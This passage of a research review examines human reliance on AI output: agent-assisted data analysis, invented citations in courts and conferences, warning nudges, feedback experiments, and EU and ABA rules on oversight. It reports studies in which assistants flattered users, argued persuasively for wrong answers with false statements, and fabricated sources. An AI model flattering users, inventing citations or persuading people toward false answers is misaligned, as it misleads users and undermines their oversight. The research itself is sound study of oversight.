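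Experts more often explored the data first, divided the task into steps and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the whole brief and accepted the agent's plan. The table groups participants by how they reviewed the agent's work and leaves out one software engineer who refused to let the agent build anything. Completeness is the score for producing everything the task required, and validity is the score for avoiding basic errors in the analysis.

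| How they reviewed the work | Participants | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected it | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

One designer sent only two prompts, one containing the entire brief and one asking whether the result met the requirements. The notebook was 100% complete, but the designer scored zero on questions about how the model worked. The four people who reviewed the work critically finished very little of it. Their higher validity score therefore covers fewer decisions, because steps they never completed, such as training a model, couldn't be graded. The original test gave applicants several days. With that much time, the critical reviewers might have produced the best notebooks, but the study can't show this.

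On average, experts scored 51% on the questions about their own work and novices scored 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. All three had left most of the work to the agent, and one of them had divided it among three further agents and run out of time before reviewing the result. This fits the KPMG finding that people with similar knowledge can get very different results. One reason may be that experts benefit little from knowing what to look for if they don't look at the output.

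### Confidence without better work

Before the task, participants rated their trust in AI, including how comfortable they were delegating important work to an AI agent. Those who trusted AI more were much more confident in their notebooks (a rank correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with having used AI (0.53), but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or more valid. With only 17 notebooks to grade for validity, a correlation had to be about 0.48 to reach statistical significance, so trust could still have had a moderate effect in either direction. Even so, trust was much more strongly correlated with confidence than with notebook quality. This agrees with the survey of weekly AI users, in which people who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking.

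Trust also rose with expertise (correlation 0.51). This appears to contradict Kopyto and colleagues, and it differs from the survey of autism specialists, where more experienced people trusted the system less. However, a quarter of the expertise questions were about how often participants already did such work with AI. People who trust AI presumably use it more often, so part of the correlation may come from how the questionnaire measured expertise. The 95% confidence interval is also very wide, roughly 0.09 to 0.78.

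In this study, expertise was both technical knowledge and subject expertise, because data scientists need to understand training data, labels and accuracy to build predictive models. The two experienced data scientists recognised the leakage using their knowledge of how models fail, which is also ordinary professional knowledge in their field. The result suggests that such knowledge can help people detect an error, but it can't separate the effect of technical knowledge from that of subject expertise.

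The study also can't show how distrust affects experts, because only one participant was both an expert and sceptical of AI. He was a data scientist with more than ten years in his role. Despite his distrust, he pasted in the brief, let the agent do the work and reviewed the result superficially, much like the trusting novices.

Low trust did not help the designer who trusted AI the least. She kept reading the agent's output carefully but admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Her notebook got a validity score of 38%. In the earlier model of how errors get through, she checked a lot but was unlikely to detect errors. She also felt she had to ask the AI because she couldn't do the task herself.

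Participants were poor judges of how much they would leave to the agent. Before the session, they rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, from 1 (the AI works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). Two researchers then rated participants' involvement in the session on the same scale, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly related. On average, novices rated themselves 1.08 points higher than the researchers did, while experts rated themselves 0.12 points lower. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because participants were describing their usual work, and a designer may well be more involved in designing an app than in predicting who will resign. But after the session, only four of the 20 changed their rating.

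Their actual behaviour was much more closely related to the results. People who stayed more involved understood their work better (0.73) and completed less of it (−0.59). A company that surveyed its staff about how carefully they supervise AI would therefore have learned little about who would understand the finished product.

Participants also had trouble finding errors in a second task, where they reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. About 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who didn't use the software under study, an exclusion stated in the text. None noticed that it interpreted a correlation as negative when the actual figure, −0.005, was practically zero. Finding that error required comparing the text with the numbers, which apparently nobody did.

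### Invented citations as a test of checking

Label leakage is hard to see even for someone who is looking at it, but anyone who looks up an invented citation will find that the source doesn't exist. If an invented citation reaches a judge or a journal, probably nobody looked it up. A person with basic technical knowledge of language models should also think to check citations first, so they are a fairly good test of whether that knowledge is enough.

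Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about false material generated by AI, most of it invented citations. The database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin doesn't consider this a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he said.

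Most of the people responsible had no lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 of the 1,492 cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Charlotin's database also lists a few people who would be expected to check others' citations, such as an arbitrator in Québec whose decision a court annulled because it relied on authorities that don't exist.

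Lawyers know how to look up a case citation and have a professional duty to do so, but some have still filed AI output without checking it. Subject expertise and formal accountability are evidently not enough to guarantee that someone checks. Some of these lawyers may have lacked basic technical knowledge. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. This is evidence that ignorance of how AI fails causes harm, although a lawyer facing a fine has an obvious reason to plead ignorance.

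Other people plainly knew that a chatbot can be wrong and still submitted its errors. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, studies misinformation and how technology misleads people, rather than how to build language models. In late 2024, he submitted an expert declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a lawsuit over a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist. Hancock explained that GPT-4o had produced them while he was using it to help draft the declaration, and the judge excluded the declaration in January 2025.

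### Researchers who build the models

The best evidence that technical knowledge isn't enough comes from AI researchers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports at least 100 invented citations. These appeared in about 1% of the papers (51 according to The Decoder and at least 53 according to Fortune, 2026), including some by researchers at leading American universities and Google. The citations also got past at least three reviewers per paper.

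GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, but university researchers have found them at other conferences too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 of them cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those came from the most recent conference. People who publish at these conferences develop and study language models for a living.

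Some of these citations would look real at a quick glance. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. It gives an example in which the title and venue were real but every listed author was wrong, though all were prominent in the field. Those names might have made the reference more convincing to a reader who knew the field well, and that reader would still have had to look it up.

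The person with the technical knowledge may not always be the one who missed the error. In a paper with six authors, the one who understands language models best may never have seen the reference list because a colleague compiled it. Each author can also assume that another has checked it. These failures are therefore weaker evidence about any individual, but they still count against the idea that a team with plenty of technical knowledge will catch even the most familiar kind of AI error.

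Large teams do seem to have an advantage, though. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compares papers across several large research archives and finds substantially higher rates of non-existent citations in papers by single authors and small teams. Authors who cited non-existent work had also published less before language models became common. Pfefferkorn's court cases show a similar pattern, as 90% of the law firms had 25 lawyers or fewer and half had only one. Most law firms are small, so some of this is to be expected. But a lawyer who works alone has nobody else to check a draft, and may be too busy to check it herself. If that is the main problem, a course on how language models work would help less than a colleague or a tool that looks up the citations.

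### Why the cases can't provide rates

Technical knowledge might still make people much more careful. Charlotin's database includes only decisions in which a court discussed false citations, so it leaves out lawyers who looked up every citation and deleted the false ones, as well as those whose false citations nobody noticed. It therefore can't show what share of lawyers who use AI file false citations, or whether lawyers do so more often than people who represent themselves.

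The conference figures come closer to a rate, because the researchers scanned nearly all the papers. About 99% of the scanned NeurIPS papers had no confirmed invented citation, which is compatible with most AI researchers checking their references well. To compare them with researchers in another field, one would also need to know how often each group uses AI. Suppose that ten of 1,000 machine-learning papers contain an invented citation, against five of 1,000 history papers. If the authors used AI for 800 of the machine-learning papers and only 200 of the history papers, the rates among AI-assisted papers are:

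$$\frac{10}{800} = 1.25\% \qquad \frac{5}{200} = 2.5\%$$

Machine-learning researchers could have twice as many papers with invented citations as researchers in other fields and still be twice as careful when they use AI, if they use it much more. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates language-model use in writing and the rate of invented citations for many subfields. Subfields that use language models more for writing also tend to have more invented citations (a correlation of 0.44).

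Trends over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to Robert, Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, errors fell without anyone becoming more competent. Some of the decline may also disappear as he finds more decisions. Subtracting these cases and the 117 recorded so far in the fourth quarter from his total leaves 944 from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin has probably added more than 200 older cases since then.

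Fewer invented citations would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains that a free online search will catch a case that doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the argument. AI-written briefs can also concede points unnecessarily, which only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice. As AI stops inventing sources, a larger share of the remaining errors will be as hard to recognise as the leakage in the notebooks.

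## What improves reliance: training, interface design and professional rules

As AI errors become harder to recognise, employers can train the people who check the output or change the conditions in which they check it. For example, they could add a warning to the screen or tell people afterwards which answers were right. Several randomised experiments published in 2026 tested changes like these. The evidence on training is thinner, although most rules and competence frameworks concentrate on it.

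### Warnings beside the AI's answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted by Qazi and colleagues in June 2026, reports a trial with 72 physicians who had all taken a course in using language models. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. A randomly chosen group also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and rated each recommendation with a red, orange or green light.

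Three language models produced the rating by each reporting a confidence score for the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, scores of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had taken a course, so the nudge evidently added something the training had not. The trial tested the lights and the accuracy figure together, so it can't show which made the difference.

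The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show whether the nudge also led physicians to reject right recommendations. Half the recommendations were wrong, which means that:

$$\frac{\text{gain on wrong recommendations} + \text{gain on right ones}}{2} = 7.6$$

If the nudge had no effect on physicians' scores when ChatGPT was right, it raised them by 15.2 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If it lowered them by 5 points when ChatGPT was right, it must have raised them by 20.2 when ChatGPT was wrong. Either way, the nudge helped overall in this trial, but a hospital's system would probably be wrong much less often. If the system were wrong in 10% of cases, the nudge would raise scores by about 1.5 points on average in the first scenario and lower them by about 2.5 in the second.

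The lights may also work less well on errors the researchers didn't plant. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which might be less likely to flag its own mistakes than ones the researchers wrote.

### Judging first, and seeing the reasoning

Hospitals could also have physicians answer before they see the AI's advice, which is one of the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. This suggests physicians should judge first, but an experiment with heart sounds found no benefit from doing so.

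In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten. Half of the participants, chosen at random, classified each recording before they saw the AI's classification and could then change their answer.

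Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, people who judged first got 52% right and the others 65%. This 13-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it helps. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

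The people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were about as accurate in those first judgements at the end as at the start, but they became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made these people doubt themselves instead of the system. The nudge in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also included an accuracy figure, and such a figure could mislead physicians in the same way if the system got worse after the hospital installed it.

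Radiologists did better when the AI showed its reasoning step by step, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. They were more likely to follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. When it listed several possible diagnoses instead, they followed wrong advice more often, perhaps because the list discouraged them from considering anything else. Radiologists can check step-by-step reasoning against the image. Requiring them to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's doesn't give them any new information about whether the AI is right.

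Hospitals can't choose between such designs by asking clinicians which one makes them more confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when it had led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Learning the right answers

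The strongest evidence for changing the setting comes from experiments on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The assistant was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind.

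| Fifth question | Students learned the right answer after each conversation | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of and had right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of and had right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

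Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how easily it persuaded students, whether it had been wrong or right on all four questions they had just discussed with it. Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback, because the researchers decided at random which of its 420 students received it. Feedback cut the bad-record assistant's success rate in persuading students from 48% to 21%.

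But feedback also made students easier to mislead when the assistant had a good record. In Experiment 3, the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question, and it persuaded 67% of the students who knew it had been right before, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Students learned from feedback how far to rely on the assistant in general, which is useful, but not how to recognise a wrong answer from a source that was usually right.

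These experiments also allow a rough comparison between changing the setting and changing the person. Across the first three, students who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. When the assistant was consistently wrong, feedback lowered persuasion by 27 points, about seven times as much. The gap is large, though the comparison somewhat overstates it, because the 3.9 points are an average over right and wrong advice, and a good course might change more than someone's enjoyment of thinking. Pay and feedback together also helped Shaw and Nave's participants tell right advice from wrong.

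### Why professionals rarely get such feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice mistakes. Most jobs also don't show people whether each decision was right. The outcome may come much later, depend on many other things or never come. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A lawyer who loses a case may not know whether the AI-drafted argument was to blame. Radiologists get biopsy results mainly for scans that looked suspicious, so they hear about a missed tumour only if the patient comes back.

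Even prompt feedback takes a long time to reveal a small error rate. If a system is wrong with probability $e$ and its errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ cases with known answers is:

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

Users will see an error in the first case they check if an assistant is always wrong. When it is wrong 5% of the time, they have only a 40% chance of seeing an error in ten cases, and they need to check 59 cases to have a 95% chance. A professional who learns the outcome of one case a month would need almost five years to check that many.

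This limits what a course in critical thinking can achieve. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically about what it said. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded 89% of them on questions they were unsure of. A course is much stronger than a line of instructions, but it can't give people the right answers to their cases at work either.

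Training can give users practice on cases with known answers, including wrong AI outputs that look right. Employers can then provide some of the feedback users would otherwise lack by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of the output and tell everyone what they found. The sample should include cases in which the person and the AI agreed, because nobody would otherwise look for errors there.

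### Learning how sure to be

Training might also improve how well people judge their own answers. Psychologists call a person's confidence calibrated if, for example, the things she considers 80% likely are true 80% of the time. Calibrated confidence is different from calibrated reliance, but it should help people achieve it. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), earlier research found that simply telling people the right answers doesn't improve the calibration of their confidence.

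The experiment tested whether people could learn it from an AI system's uncertainty. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that are evidence of cancer when there are too many. They judged 100 pictures with feedback and another 100 with predictions from an AI system that was 94% accurate, then worked alone.

Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, that matched its real accuracy. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

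The researchers sorted each person's estimates into five ranges of probability and calculated:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5} n_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

Here $N$ is the total number of estimates, $n_k$ is the number in range $k$, $p_k$ is the average estimate in that range and $o_k$ is the share of cells in that range that were blasts. Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities improved, and its error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. In square-root terms, the typical gap between the group's estimates and the truth shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20.

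These novices started out overconfident, and an AI that was nearly always certain gave them no example of caution to copy. Those who did copy caution became more cautious in general. They didn't become better than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells, or learn which cells deserved more doubt.

The participants took the final test without AI, so nobody knows whether they would have relied on it more wisely. General caution could help people accept a correction when they are wrong, but it could also lead them to give up a right answer. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians lost confidence in their own judgements without becoming less accurate, which shows that the second risk is real. A display that teaches caution may also be poor for making decisions. The paper cites research in which AI-assisted decisions became more accurate when the AI appeared more certain, and it argues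 that designers should keep a model's accurate probabilities available and disclose any adjustment to them.

### Courses in reasoning and ethics

The evidence for reasoning and ethical competence comes almost entirely from comparing people who already differed in them. None of the trials discussed so far taught either one on its own and then tested whether people accepted correct AI outputs and rejected wrong ones. The ethics course for nursing students included no test of reliance, and the tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* had no comparison group.

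Employers therefore have no good estimate of what such a course would achieve. People who enjoy thinking may resist wrong advice because of habits formed over many years, which a two-day course may not produce. But the course might work very well, since a specific routine such as opening every cited source is easier to learn than a general disposition to think.

### What the European Union requires

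The EU's AI Act has two provisions on the competence of people who work with AI. One of them, Article 4, covers AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened it in July 2026. Companies that supply or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate. They must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason.

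The Act's definition of AI literacy covers technical knowledge, skill and awareness of harm, so Article 4 doesn't favour one competence over another. The evidence supports the article's requirement to consider the context in which staff will use the system, because a radiologist and a recruiter need to look for different errors. There is less support for treating a course as a safeguard, yet an employer can now comply by offering training without checking whether staff catch more errors afterwards. Testing staff with planted errors would be more informative. Requiring a minimum score on a literacy questionnaire would not have solved the problem, since such scores are a poor measure of whether people rely on AI wisely.

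The European Commission's *Article 14* text covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, overrule it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

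Article 14 therefore requires technical knowledge and reasoning, and it makes the supplier responsible for a design that supports both. The experiments with warning lights and step-by-step explanations support this focus on design. The evidence that awareness of automation bias helps is much weaker. Skitka's students knew that their flight aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions, and the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored lower when the advice they received contained errors.

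The article also doesn't define successful oversight. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants met neither standard consistently. They scored 81% when the AI was right 90% of the time, and as the AI became less accurate, they did worse than they could unaided. The researchers therefore suggest giving hospitals and developers some of the responsibility for detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor thousands of cases at once.

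For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately. If each person missed half of the false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only a quarter would get past both. Much of this benefit would disappear if the second person saw the first one's verdict.

### What lawyers must know and check

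The American Bar Association's July 2024 guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tools can and can't do, but don't have to become experts in the technology. They must also check the output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

This combination of basic technical knowledge and responsibility for checking fits the evidence on false citations and on accountability. The opinion is only advisory, though. American courts have dealt with many more false citations from lawyers since 2024, but lawyers have also used AI more, so the increase doesn't show that the opinion failed.

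Opinion 512 also allows lawyers to rely on a tool's track record. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read the rest in full. This is a sensible way to get feedback that lawyers would otherwise lack, but the sample has to be large enough. A tool that gets 5% of summaries wrong has a 21% chance of producing 30 correct ones in a row. The sample should also resemble the remaining contracts.

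### What the competence frameworks emphasise

Kopyto and colleagues compare several frameworks that schools and employers can use to plan training, and describe UNESCO's as strongly emphasising ethics, inclusion and social responsibility. That emphasis may be right for teaching people when they should use AI at all, which experiments on reliance don't address. But researchers haven't tested whether teaching ethics makes people reject wrong answers.

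The framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU divides AI literacy into understanding, using, evaluating and creating with AI. Evaluating has the most direct support as a way to improve reliance, and creating has the least support. In the fact-checking study by Lau and colleagues, the questions about verification predicted accuracy almost as well as the whole scale did.

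The July 2026 regulation mentions this framework and DigComp, the EU's framework for citizens' digital skills, as resources governments could use when they support employers. The OECD and EU wrote the first for primary and secondary schools, so it would need considerable adaptation for a hospital. DigComp 2.2 treats AI mainly as an extension of general digital skills and, as Kopyto and colleagues note, doesn't explicitly cover algorithmic bias.

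### The case for keeping technical content

A course should still teach people what they need to know about how their own tools fail, even if its designers accept Kopyto and colleagues' claim and cut other technical content to make room for reasoning and ethics. The warning about errors in *Check the box!* and the workshop for French pupils both included technical content and had encouraging results. The studies didn't test the effect of that content separately, but they give no reason to remove it.

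A better objection is that technical knowledge goes out of date. Jones and colleagues found that when a GPT-4.5 assistant flattered people in its opening message, it was more likely to persuade them. A course could teach people to be suspicious of flattery. But GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations, and the newer GPT-5 did so in only 8%. People who had learned to treat flattery as a warning sign would have found GPT-5 more trustworthy, even though both models made false statements in nearly every conversation in which they argued for a wrong answer.

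This supports keeping the technical content of training specific and up to date. A radiology department could spend an hour every few months reviewing recent errors its software made in a sample of cases the department has checked. Most radiologists don't need to know how to train a model, but some of their colleagues need deeper knowledge to notice when a software update or a change in the patient population has made the system less accurate. The heart-sound experiment suggests that someone reading one recording at a time usually won't notice the decline.
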